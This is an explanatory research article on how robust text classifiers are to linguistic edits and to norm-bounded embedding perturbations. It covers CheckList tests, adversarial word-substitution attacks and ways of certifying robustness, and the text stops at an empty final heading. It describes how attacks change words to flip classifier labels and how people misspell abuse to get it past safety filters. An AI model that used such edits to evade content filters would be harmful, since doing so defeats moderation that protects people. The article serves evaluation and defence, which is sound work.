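# Robustness of text classifiers to linguistic rules and to norm-bounded perturbations

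## Text classifiers, embeddings and the two meanings of robustness

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list. A spam filter chooses between "spam" and "not spam", a language identifier picks one language out of many, and a sentiment classifier decides whether a film review is positive or negative. People call a classifier robust when changes to its input do not cause errors, but researchers use the word in two senses, and a classifier can be robust in the first sense but not the second. In the first sense, the output has to stay the same for every change, up to a fixed size, to the numbers that represent a text. In the second, the output has to stay correct when someone rewrites the text, for instance by paraphrasing or negating it.

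### What a text classifier does

The oldest way to build a classifier is to write rules by hand. *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2025), gives the example of a rule that labels a text positive if it contains "love" and the word before it is not "don't". Such rules are fragile. This one wrongly labels "I can't say I love it" as positive. Most classifiers therefore learn from examples. People collect texts and label each one correctly, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the classifier until its outputs fit those labels as closely as it can make them.

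A two-label classifier gives a text a score between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that the text is positive. Above 0.5 the answer is "positive", otherwise "negative". Logistic regression, the simplest kind of classifier that Jurafsky and Martin describe, computes the score from a weighted sum. In their worked example, each word from a list of positive words adds 2.5 and each word from a list of negative words subtracts 5. For a review with three positive and two negative words, these contributions add up to −2.5. Four further features and a constant bring the total to 0.833. A function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 turns this into a score of 0.70, so the review counts as positive. Another negative word would have brought the score well below 0.5. Robustness concerns which changes to a text move the score across 0.5, and whether they should.

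Newer classifiers learn their own features instead of counting words from a list. One can also skip the training and prompt a large language model for a label. All of these methods compute with numbers, so the words must first be converted to numbers.

### Words as vectors

A vector is a list of numbers. A vector of two numbers marks a point on a sheet of paper. A vector of 256 numbers can't be drawn, but distances between such vectors are calculated the same way. An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent a word, a token (a word or a piece of one) or a whole sentence.

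Embeddings rest on the distributional hypothesis, an idea from 1950s linguistics that words in similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Embeddings*, illustrate it with "ongchoi", a word most English speakers do not know. Someone who sees it near "garlic", "rice" and "salty", words that also appear near "spinach" and "chard", will guess that it is a leafy green. A computer can do something similar by counting neighbouring words. In Jurafsky and Martin's Wikipedia counts, "cherry" has "pie" nearby 442 times and "computer" twice, while the figures for "digital" are 5 and 1,670. These counts give the vectors (442, 2) and (5, 1670), which are far apart. "Strawberry", at (60, 0), is much nearer to "cherry".

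The embeddings in current models are shorter than a full table of counts, and an algorithm learns them from large amounts of text. Static embeddings give a word the same vector wherever it occurs, while contextual embeddings, such as those of the language model BERT, give it a different vector in each sentence. The "mouse" on a desk and the "mouse" in a barn can therefore have different vectors.

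Embeddings help a classifier greatly because it can classify a review full of words absent from its training data, provided those words lie near words that were present. But words can appear in similar contexts without having similar meanings. "Good" and "bad", for example, describe the same nouns in the same positions. *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) lists the nearest neighbours of "good" in a film-review classifier trained in the ordinary way. "Bad" came third, ahead of "excellent" and "nice", even though it suggests the opposite verdict on a film.

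There are two common ways to represent a sentence as a vector. One is to lay the word vectors end to end. Miyato and colleagues used 256 numbers per word for their film reviews, and at that size "the movie was good" becomes a list of 1,024 numbers. The other is a sentence embedding, which turns a sentence of any length into a vector of fixed length. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) use sentence embeddings in *NLP Verification*, a study of how to prove properties of language classifiers.

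### Norms and balls

A norm measures the length of a vector. The distance between two vectors is the norm of their difference. Two norms matter most here, and the points (2.0, 1.0) and (2.3, 1.4) can show how they differ. Subtracting the first point from the second gives (0.3, 0.4).

- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length: √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- The L-infinity norm, or max norm, is the size of the largest single change: 0.4.

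A norm ball is the set of all vectors within some distance, usually written epsilon, of a given vector under a chosen norm. With epsilon at 0.45, the second point lies inside the L-infinity ball around the first but outside the L2 ball. In two dimensions, the L2 ball is a disc. The L-infinity ball is a square, because each number can change by up to epsilon regardless of how much the other changes. With more dimensions the square becomes a cube, and some authors use the terms epsilon-ball and epsilon-cube to distinguish the two.

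The gap between the norms widens as vectors gain dimensions. If each of the 1,024 numbers for "the movie was good" moves by 0.1, the L-infinity distance is still 0.1, but the L2 distance is 0.1 × √1024, or 3.2. A value of epsilon therefore means little without knowing the norm and the number of dimensions.

### From pixels to words

The interest in norm balls comes from research on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" for images with alterations that a person can hardly see but that change a classifier's answer. They searched for the alteration with the smallest L2 norm that would do this. They assumed that such a small change cannot alter what the image shows, so the correct label stays the same and a different answer must be a mistake. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) made the same argument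 with the L-infinity norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard any difference smaller than 1/255 of the full range, and a classifier should not react to a change too small for the file to record. Words cannot be changed in such small steps, since no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "great". Miyato and colleagues still applied the definition to text, by leaving the words unchanged and moving their embeddings a short distance.

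Norm-bounded perturbations suit text less well than images. Casadio and colleagues point out that every point in the space of images is a valid image, whereas only a tiny fraction of the vectors near a sentence correspond to any sentence. Miyato and colleagues acknowledged that a shifted embedding "does not map to any word" and that an attacker presumably has no access to the embeddings inside someone else's model. They proposed their method as a way to train more accurate classifiers and said explicitly that it was not a defence.

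Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, also attacked a film-review classifier, but they used only real words as replacements. Their procedure finds the direction in which a word's vector would have to move to change the output, then picks the word closest to that direction from a dictionary of 10,000. Unlike an invisible pixel change, however, a different word may call for a different label. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, note that changing a single word can drastically alter what a paragraph means. They consider paraphrase the true counterpart of image noise, but reliable paraphrases are hard to generate because most edits to a sentence change its meaning.

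### Two senses of robustness

Suppose a classifier of film reviews correctly labels the sentence "the movie was good" as positive. The following four inputs could replace that sentence.

| New input | How it differs | Correct label |
|---|---|---|
| A vector very close to the embedding of "the movie was good" | It corresponds to no words at all | None of its own; researchers assume "positive" |
| "the film was good" | One word replaced by a synonym | Positive |
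| "an enjoyable thriller" | The same verdict with no word in common | Positive |
| "the movie was not good" | One word added | Negative |

The three sentences come from *The King is Naked* (La Malfa and Kwiatkowska, 2021), which contrasts the two senses of robustness.

The first sense is norm-ball robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same label to every vector in the norm ball around an input. The ball includes the wordless vector, and it also includes "the film was good" if it is large enough to reach from "movie" to "film". It does not cover "an enjoyable thriller", because swapping words for their neighbours one at a time will not produce that phrase. If the word vectors are concatenated, the lengths also differ, since the phrase has three words and 768 numbers while the input has four words and 1,024. Many models pad short texts to the same length, which makes a comparison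 possible but does not make the two texts close. The negated sentence has five words, so its length differs from the input's too.

A sentence embedding removes the mismatch in length, but which sentences count as close then depends on where the embedding puts them. It may well put "the movie was not good" nearer to the original than "an enjoyable thriller", since the first shares four words with the original.

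If the ball is wide enough to allow "film" in place of "movie", it may also allow "bad" in place of "good". A classifier that labels "the movie was good" as positive and is robust over the whole ball would then also label "the movie was bad" as positive.

The second sense, semantic robustness, is defined by linguistic rules instead of distance. A linguistic rule is a procedure that rewrites a text according to some linguistic phenomenon, such as paraphrase or negation, with a known correct label for each result. A classifier is semantically robust to a rule if it does about as well on the rewritten texts as on ordinary ones. Replacing "movie" with "film" is a label-preserving edit, meaning that the correct label stays the same, and so is the change to "an enjoyable thriller". Inserting "not" is a label-changing edit. The classifier should keep its answer after the first two edits and change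 it after the third. The vector that corresponds to no word is irrelevant to semantic robustness, because no rule for rewriting sentences can produce it.

### Over-sensitivity and over-stability

A classifier can make a different error on each kind of edit. Over-sensitivity means changing the output when the correct label has not changed, as when a classifier calls "the movie was good" positive and "the film was good" negative. Over-stability means keeping the output when the correct label has changed, as when a classifier calls both "the movie was good" and "the movie was not good" positive.

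Jia and Liang drew this distinction to separate their work from the research on images. Image classifiers fail because they treat two nearly identical pictures as different, whereas the systems that Jia and Liang studied, which answer questions about a paragraph, fail because they treat sentences with similar wording but different meanings as the same. In one of their examples, a system that relies on shared words will confuse a statement that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 with a statement that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881.

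Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, turned the pair into two families of tests for chat systems, called "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change". Should-Not-Change tests include rewriting "She bought a bike" as "She purchased a bicycle". Should-Change tests include replacing "install" with "uninstall" in technical advice and turning "I want some coffee" into "I don't want some coffee", where an assistant that promises to bring coffee in both cases has missed the negation.

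Papers use different names for these two failures. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) calls over-sensitive cases "fickle" adversarial examples and over-stable cases "obstinate" ones. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) calls them sensitivity-based and invariance-based, and shows that over-stability is also possible with images. Altering just 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into what people read as a 5, and a classifier that still answers "3" is wrong. Even for images, the old assumption that a small change preserves the label therefore depends on how small the change is and how it is measured.

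A classifier can easily avoid either error if the other is ignored. For example, a classifier could answer "positive" to the exact words "the movie was good" and "negative" to everything else. It would never be over-stable to edits of that sentence, because any edit flips its answer, but it would wrongly label "the film was good" and "an enjoyable thriller" negative.

A classifier that answers "positive" to every input never changes its output, so its rate of over-sensitivity is zero. For the same reason, it is norm-ball robust around every sentence, for any norm and any epsilon. To measure over-stability, Chen and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues start with inputs that the classifier labels correctly, which here are all the positive reviews. The classifier still answers "positive" after every edit that makes one of those reviews negative, so its rate of over-stability is 100 per cent.

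## Deciding which edits should leave the label unchanged

Before testing a classifier on edited texts, we must decide whether it should keep its label, change it in a known direction, or decline to answer for each text. The right choice depends on the task as well as the edit. Inserting "not" into "the movie was good" should change a sentiment classifier's label from "positive" to "negative", but a topic classifier should still answer "film". *Sibylvariant Transformations for Robust Text Classification* (2022) gives a similar example, in which adding random words to a text generally leaves its topic unchanged but can change whether it is grammatical. The classifier should decline to answer when a text does not belong to the task, as in La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's example of a risotto recipe given to a classifier of film reviews. Declining may also be right when people cannot agree on a label.

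### Preserving the label and preserving the meaning

Researchers often describe harmless edits as "meaning-preserving", but *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) distinguishes preserving a text's meaning from preserving its correct label. Changing "the movie was good" to "an enjoyable thriller" alters the meaning by adding a genre, but both texts are positive. A classifier outputs only a label, so label preservation is the relevant criterion. It is also less strict, so a test based on it can include many more edits.

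An edit that preserves meaning should leave the label unchanged only if "meaning" covers everything the label depends on. Two sentences can state much the same facts in different tones, and a safety filter may have to take the tone into account. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) studies filters that score language models' replies from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe), and treats large differences between paraphrases as a fault. One filter gave "They are required to return to their respective national jurisdictions" a score of 0.50 and "They should go back to their own country" a score of 0.02. The first reads like a legal notice and the second like a taunt, so a lower score for the second is defensible. In another pair, "Don't let anyone in" scored 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access" scored 0.90. The second instruction is less strict, because it lets authorised people in. Counting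 these differences as errors assumes that the label should stay the same.

Edits that researchers expect to preserve the label often change it. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, surveyed 378 people about reviews altered by nine attacks, programs that search for word changes that make a classifier fail. Participants gave 28.14 per cent of the altered reviews a different label from the original. They also disagreed with the official label of 11.22 per cent of unaltered reviews, so the edits account for roughly 17 percentage points. Participants chose the original label for 87.5 per cent of the reviews altered by an attack called IGA, but for only 55.4 per cent of those altered by BAE or CLARE, which is little better than chance. But even IGA replaced "amateurish" with "enthusiastic" in an example from *TCAB* (2022), a collection of attacked texts.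 A test that assumes the label is preserved counts a classifier as wrong for correctly changing its answer after that edit.

### Eight edits and four tasks

The table below shows whether each edit should leave the label unchanged in each task. In the entailment task, a classifier decides whether a premise makes a hypothesis true ("entailment"), makes it false ("contradiction") or leaves it open ("neutral"), where the premise and hypothesis are each one sentence. The entailment column assumes that the correct label before the edit is "entailment" and that only the hypothesis is edited. A safety filter decides whether a message is acceptable.

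| Edit | Sentiment | Topic | Entailment | Safety filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Synonym | Keep | Keep | Keep, if the sense fits | Keep, unless the new word is an insult |
| Paraphrase | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep, if the tone is the same |
| Active to passive | Keep | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Negation | Change | Keep | Change | Depends on the statement |
| Double negation ("good" to "not bad") | Keep, or move to neutral | Keep | Keep | Usually keep |
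| Changed name | Usually keep | Usually keep | Change | Depends on the target |
| Changed number | Keep, unless it is a rating | Keep | Usually change | Usually keep |

A typo should leave the label unchanged only if a reader can still recover the intended word. One wrong letter turns "the movie was not good" into "the movie was now good", which changes the verdict. Keeping the label unchanged is especially important for safety filters, because people deliberately misspell abuse to get it past them. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, therefore includes missing letters, added spaces and digits in place of letters, and the label stays "hateful" in every case.

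Whether two words are synonyms depends on context. Chen and colleagues point out that "competition" can be a synonym of "race" but cannot replace it in "the whole race of human kind", where "race" has a different sense. Changing a sentence from active to passive preserves its meaning only if the names swap places, so "Anna loves Benjamin" can become "Benjamin is loved by Anna" but not "Anna is loved by Benjamin".

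Negating a whole hypothesis swaps the labels "entailment" and "contradiction", but a neutral pair stays neutral because a premise that leaves a statement open also leaves its negation open. Reversing one word in the premise may not change the label. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the premise "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" still supports "we should have some outdoor activities" after "great" becomes "bad". The effect of double negation also depends on which sentence changes. The premise that a film was good entails that it was not bad, but the premise that it was "not bad" does not entail that it was good.

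In safety filtering, a negated statement can be hateful or non-hateful. Röttger and colleagues label the statement that no member of a group deserves to die as non-hateful, and the statement that a group's lives do not matter as hateful. Whether replacing a group's name changes the label depends on the filter's policy. Röttger and colleagues define hate speech as abuse aimed at people for belonging to a protected group, such as a religion or nationality. Replacing the target of a hateful statement with another protected group should therefore keep the label, while replacing it with cauliflower should change it. They count "Artists are parasites to our society" as non-hateful because professions are not among their protected groups. A filter for abuse in general could reasonably label it abusive.

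Names and numbers can determine the label in other tasks too. In a film review, changing "9 out of 10" to "2 out of 10" reverses the verdict, as does comparing the film to a famous flop instead of a famous masterpiece. Replacing a footballer's name with a president's may change the topic of a short text from sport to politics. In medical advice, changing "2 tablets" to "40 tablets" makes a harmless message dangerous.

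### Writing the decisions down with CheckList

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, introduced a method called CheckList for turning such decisions into tests. Its user fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities, such as vocabulary, negation, handling of names and resistance to typos. The columns are three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple texts with known labels, all aimed at one behaviour. A template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing produces "I didn't love the food" along with every other combination of the words on its lists.
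- An invariance test applies an edit that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. For example, changing the destination in a tweet to an airline should not change its sentiment.
- A directional expectation test applies an edit with a known effect. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet should not make its score more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare the model's outputs before and after the edit, so they work on unlabelled texts. A test can also allow more than one label. For "The food is not poor", CheckList accepts either "positive" or "neutral".

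In November 2019, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services sold by Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and they got similar results in April 2020. They also tested the language models BERT and RoBERTa after training them on film reviews. The table gives the percentage of cases each system failed.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | Invariance | 5.6 | 10.2 | 10.4 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
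| Change a location | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Neutral words between "not" and the praise | Minimum functionality | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

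Ribeiro and colleagues chose to publish tests with high failure rates, so these numbers do not describe typical performance even for 2020. But they show how ordinary accuracy figures can miss a specific weakness. BERT was right on 91.5 per cent of the film-review sentences containing a negation in its usual benchmark. Current language models are far more capable, although *perturber* (2026) still lists harmless edits that turn their correct answers into wrong ones.

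Writing the expectations down also helped people find faults. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those given CheckList's capabilities and templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 bugs worth fixing on average, while those without help wrote 5.8 tests and found 2.2 such bugs. A Microsoft team that had already tested its sentiment service extensively found new bugs with CheckList in a session of about five hours.

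None of the three test types is designed to let a classifier decline to answer. Röttger and colleagues avoided the problem by leaving out texts without a clear label. They excluded humour because, as one interviewee said, whether a joke is hateful is "a value judgment thing". Five annotators then labelled each of 3,901 test cases. Röttger and colleagues dropped any case where fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with all others from the same template, which left 3,728. The remaining tests have clear labels, but a classifier in use will also receive the kinds of text they removed.

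### Sarcasm, dialect and "not bad"

"The movie was good" is negative if the writer is being sarcastic. *Spoken in Jest, Detected in Earnest* (2025), a review of research on sarcasm, reports that sarcasm intensifies as the wording becomes more positive. Changing "good" to "magnificent" should therefore raise the score of a sincere review but may lower the score of a sarcastic one, so a directional test that ignores sarcasm can require the wrong change in score.

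It is also unclear whose reading should decide the label. In iSarcasmEval, a dataset described in *SarcasmBench* (2024), the writers label their own texts. In a dataset described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025), each text is rated from 1 to 6 by its speaker and by four to six observers. Observers do not fully agree with each other either. *Yor-Sarc* (2026) compares datasets by kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two English datasets score between 0.56 and 0.67, and 436 texts in Yorùbá average 0.77. It is still fair to expect a classifier's output to stay the same after typos and most changes of name, because these rarely affect whether a text is sarcastic. Rewording can add or remove the exaggeration that signals sarcasm, so some variation in the output is reasonable.

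The case for invariance is stronger with dialect. Wang and colleagues list dialect among the natural differences that should not make a classifier perform worse. A verdict on a film is the same in any dialect, and a safety filter is unfair if it blocks one community's ordinary speech more often than another's. But translating a text into standard English word by word does not always preserve the label. A slur can be an insult from an outsider and friendly among members of the group it names. Röttger and colleagues label such reclaimed uses non-hateful, and the four systems they tested classified only 18.5 to 39.5 per cent of them correctly. Speakers of the dialect therefore need to judge which rewordings are equivalent.

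In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured how far negation, as in "not bad", shifts sentiment. They had people compare words and phrases, then converted the choices into scores from −1 to 1. Negation lowered positive words by 0.926 on average and raised negative words by 0.791. "Good" scored 0.556, so an average shift would take it to −0.37 rather than −0.556, its exact opposite. The effect varies between phrases. "Never good" scored −0.542 and "never easy" −0.112, while "never better" scored +0.666 because it is praise.

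In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives*, Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues (2024) tracked the mouse movements of 78 people as they placed phrases on scales such as "bad" to "good". For negated phrases, the cursor moved first towards the adjective and then towards its opposite. On average it stopped short of where people placed the opposite word, so "not bad" ended up below "good". The final positions for negated phrases were also more spread out. Both results held when another 55 people did the task without feedback on their answers.

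Whether replacing "good" with "not bad" should leave the label unchanged depends on how fine the labels are. If the only labels are "positive" and "negative", it is reasonable to require "positive" for both. On a five-star scale, a classifier can correctly give "good" four stars and "not bad" three.

### Texts on which annotators disagree

The correct label of a text usually means the one that most annotators chose. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) describes how this can give similar sentences opposite labels. If two sentences contain the same phrase but different people label each one, most of the first group may find the phrase offensive while most of the second do not. A classifier trained on such data learns from labels that are not invariant. Disagreement between annotators is not rare. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) compared several language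 models' labels for texts from the safety dataset BeaverTails, and every pair of models disagreed on 10 to 20 per cent of them. Earlier work had found that people disagree on such tasks even more.

Annotators can disagree because they believe different labels are right or because they make errors in expressing their beliefs. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates these two sources of disagreement. Differences in belief can be systematic. Among four annotators of entailment pairs in *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026), one chose "neutral" most often and another "contradiction". More careful annotation would reduce the errors but not the differences in belief.

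These differences limit how accurate any classifier can be. If six out of ten readers call a review positive and four call it negative, no single label can agree with more than 60 per cent of them. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) is an attempt to estimate this limit. The limit matters for semantic robustness, which compares accuracy on edited texts with accuracy on ordinary ones. If an edit makes texts more ambiguous, as the wider spread in Zuanazzi and colleagues' experiment suggests negation does, accuracy may fall even for the best possible classifier. A fair test would also measure how much annotators agree on the edited texts.

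A classifier should be consistent even when the correct label is disputed. An invariance test checks only whether the output stays the same after an edit, so it makes sense even if nobody knows the correct label. If a moderator removes one post and leaves up another that differs only by a typo, the person who wrote the first has a legitimate complaint, however contentious the post was. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, accept variation in open-ended work such as summarising or creative writing, but argue that many high-stakes decisions require consistency across rephrasings.

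The argument for tolerating some flips is that a small shift in opinion can change the label. Suppose a slight change of tone reduces the share of readers who find a post acceptable from 51 to 49 per cent. The majority label flips, and a classifier that tracks readers' opinions perfectly will flip as well. This argument applies only when the edit affects how people read the text, which typos and most changes of name do not. A sensible compromise is to require a constant label on every text for typos and those changes of name, and to require only that the score move little when a disputed text is reworded. CheckList's invariance tests already allow some slack of this kind, because they count a changed answer as a failure only if the probability also moves by more than 0.1.

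The remaining option is to withhold the label. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) does this for entailment and hate speech. One model classifies the text and a second estimates how a crowd of annotators would divide over it. The system abstains if the classifier's distribution over labels is far from the crowd's estimated distribution. The two would be close if the crowd were evenly divided and the classifier equally unsure, so Khurana and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for uncertainty. To train the second model for entailment, they used pairs with 100 annotations each. For hate speech, where no dataset had more than five annotations per text, they modelled individual annotators who had each labelled over 2,000 texts. The system outperformed existing abstention methods on entailment and roughly matched them on hate speech.

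The drawback of abstaining is that a person must then decide or nobody does. A classifier that always abstains would pass every invariance test, so its flip rate has to be reported with its coverage, the share of texts it answers. Agreement among annotators does not guarantee a good label either. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, point out that the group a statement targets may be a small fraction of the annotators, so a majority can outvote the people best placed to say whether it is offensive. They instead predict the ratings of the targeted group. By that standard, a rewording preserves the label only if members of that group would judge both versions alike.

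## Specifying robustness as a ball in embedding space

To test or prove that a classifier is robust, we need an exact set of inputs and a requirement on its output for all of them, not just knowledge of which edits should leave a label unchanged. Many researchers use a norm ball around the text's embedding as the set and require the same label throughout. This is convenient because a norm and a radius define the whole set, so nobody has to write paraphrases. But it assumes that points near the original should share its label, and a sentence with the opposite meaning can be closer to the original in embedding space than a paraphrase is.

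### Continuous and discrete robustness

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska define two versions of the requirement. In both, x is the concatenation of a text's word vectors, and the ball is the set of vectors x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε.

- A classifier f is continuously robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every vector x′ in the ball.
- It is discretely robust at x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the ball that consists entirely of embeddings of real words.

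Norm-ball robustness, also called continuous robustness, implies discrete robustness, because a classifier that gives one label to the whole ball gives that label to every vector in it that is made of real words. The converse is false in general, since a classifier can change its label at a vector in the ball that corresponds to no word.

An invented example shows how. Suppose that each word vector has two numbers, that "the movie was" stays fixed, and that the last word is one of these three:

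| Word | Vector |
|---|---|
| good | (1.0, 0.2) |
| bad | (0.9, −0.1) |
| nice | (1.2, 0.6) |

A classifier that outputs "positive" whenever the last word's second number is above zero labels all three sentences correctly. An L2 ball of radius 0.3 around "good" contains neither of the other words, so the classifier is automatically discretely robust at that radius. But the ball does contain the vector (1.0, −0.05), which is 0.25 from "good" and which the classifier labels negative, so continuous robustness fails at 0.3. It holds only for radii below 0.2, even though the classifier correctly labels every sentence that the three words can form.

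La Malfa and Kwiatkowska consider continuous robustness ill-posed for language because the ball can include vectors that correspond to no word. If the classifier gives even a small region of these vectors a different label, the ball cannot grow past that region, even if every real replacement further out leaves the label unchanged.

The argument for the continuous version is computational. If each word of an 80-word review has four possible replacements, the review has 5⁸⁰ variants, or nearly 10⁵⁶, too many for any computer to check one by one. Because a ball is a simple shape, there are methods that bound a network's output over all of it at once. The ball includes vectors that match no word, but allowing them makes the calculation feasible, and a proof of robustness over the ball also covers every variant inside it.

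### Norm, radius and representation

The norm determines how the permitted change is divided among the words. Under L-infinity, all four words of "the movie was good" can move the full distance at once. Under L2, the radius limits their combined movement, so shifting one word by 0.3 and another by 0.4 reaches a radius of 0.5. A specification can also give each word its own L2 ball, or limit the number of changed words regardless of how far each one moves. Limiting the number suits an attacker who can replace only a few words, but even a limit of one word allows "bad" to replace "good", which reverses the meaning of the sentence.

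The radius has no natural unit, because word vectors lack a reference point like the 1/255 steps of an image file. If all of a model's embeddings became ten times as long, the same epsilon would permit only a tenth as much relative change. Miyato and colleagues normalised their embeddings because the classifier could otherwise make the perturbations negligible by learning very large embeddings. The scale of the radius also depends heavily on the norm. In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) perturb the embeddings of a language model with three billion parameters, with a radius of 0.1 under L2 but 0.0005 under L-infinity.

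The centre of the ball can be a sequence of word vectors, a sequence of token vectors or a single sentence embedding. A ball around word vectors covers word-for-word replacement, and also deletion if the model has a vector for an empty position. A ball around token vectors does not cover a typo that changes the number of tokens. For example, "good" may be one token and the typo "goood" two or three.

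Nobody can list all the sentences whose embeddings lie in a ball around a given sentence's embedding. One can only embed candidates, such as "an enjoyable thriller", and check whether their vectors fall inside it. The ball also specifies robustness only for the part of the system after the encoder, the model that turns a sentence into a vector. If the encoder maps a paraphrase to a point outside the ball, the classifier can give the same label everywhere in the ball and still misclassify the paraphrase.

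### No radius works if the order is wrong

In the invented example, the L2 distance from "good" to "bad" is √(0.1² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.32, and the distance from "good" to "nice" is √(0.2² + 0.4²) ≈ 0.45. Any L2 ball centered on "good" that contains "nice" therefore also contains "bad".

| Radius | Words in the ball | Result for a robust classifier that labels "good" correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.32 | good | It may label "nice" wrongly |
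| From 0.32 to just under 0.45 | good, bad | It must label "bad" wrongly and may label "nice" wrongly |
| 0.45 or more | good, bad, nice | It labels "nice" correctly and must label "bad" wrongly |

Under L-infinity, the distances from "good" become 0.3 for "bad" and 0.4 for "nice", so "bad" is still nearer. Because "bad" is closer to "good" in both coordinates, switching between these norms cannot make "nice" the nearer word.

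The same reasoning applies to any text with a label-changing edit at distance c and a label-preserving edit at a greater distance p. The ball needs a radius of at least p to cover the label-preserving edit, but it then also contains the label-changing edit. A classifier that is robust over this ball and correct on the original text must misclassify the label-changing edit. A better classifier would not help, because the requirement itself forces the error. The argument does not depend on embeddings. If distance is the number of changed words, "the movie was bad" is one step from "the movie was good", while "an enjoyable thriller" is much further away.

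Which words count as close depends on the measure of distance, so one response is to look for a better measure. Measured by angle, "nice" is about 15 degrees from "good" and "bad" is about 18, so the word with the similar meaning is closer, as it should be. Tramèr and colleagues ask whether any distance could be right everywhere. They say a distance is aligned with the oracle (the ideal judge of labels) if, for every input x, all inputs with the same label as x are nearer to x than any input with a different label. They prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task.

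The idea behind the proof is that an aligned distance would already be a perfect classifier. With such a distance for film reviews, someone could keep one positive and one negative review and give each new review the label of the nearer one. Alignment guarantees that a positive review is nearer to the positive example and a negative review is nearer to the negative example, so every label would be correct.

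Alignment is a very strong requirement, however, because every positive review must be closer to every other positive review than to any negative one. A ball around a single text is useful as long as the permitted edits of that text are closer to it than the forbidden ones. This can hold for some texts and some kinds of edit, and researchers can measure how often it does.

### Lists of synonyms and other shapes

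Another response is to list the permitted substitutions instead of using distance, as Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) do in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*. Each word has a list of similar words, and the classifier must give the same label to every text made by replacing any number of words with entries from their lists. If "movie" can become "film" or "picture" and "good" can become "nice" or "great", "the movie was good" has nine versions, including the original. These versions form a discrete counterpart of the ball. The list for "good" can include "nice" and leave out "bad", however close "bad" is to "good" in the embedding space.

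Lists also have drawbacks. Someone has to make them, and a program that fills them with the nearest neighbours in an ordinary embedding will include antonyms again. They permit only word-for-word replacement, so they still exclude "an enjoyable thriller". Small shifts in meaning can also add up. Changing "very" to "fairly" or "good" to "decent" may leave a review positive, but making both changes turns "very good" into "fairly decent", which could be lukewarm.

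There are again too many combinations to check one by one, so a proof may enclose the listed words in a continuous shape. In the invented example, the smallest box around "good" and "nice" runs from 1.0 to 1.2 in the first number and from 0.2 to 0.6 in the second, and "bad" lies outside it. A shape fitted to the permitted words can therefore work when no ball does, although a longer list needs a bigger box, which may include an antonym.

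A ball also treats all directions alike, but paraphrases may move an embedding farther in some directions than in others. Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, measure how far and in which direction a language model's internal vectors move when a text is paraphrased and when its meaning changes. They look for directions in which the vectors move a lot when the meaning changes but little when the text is paraphrased, and keep only the part of each vector that lies along those directions.

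In the invented example, discarding the direction from "good" to "nice" puts "nice" exactly on "good" and leaves "bad" 0.045 away, so a ball of radius 0.04 around "good" contains "nice" but not "bad". However, a word at (0.8, −0.2), as far from "good" as "nice" is but on the opposite side, would also land on "good", and that word could well be even harsher than "bad". How much this matters depends on how much paraphrases and changes of meaning move the vector along the same directions. Dasgupta and colleagues report that changes of meaning mostly move it outside the directions of paraphrase.

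### Images that change class inside the ball

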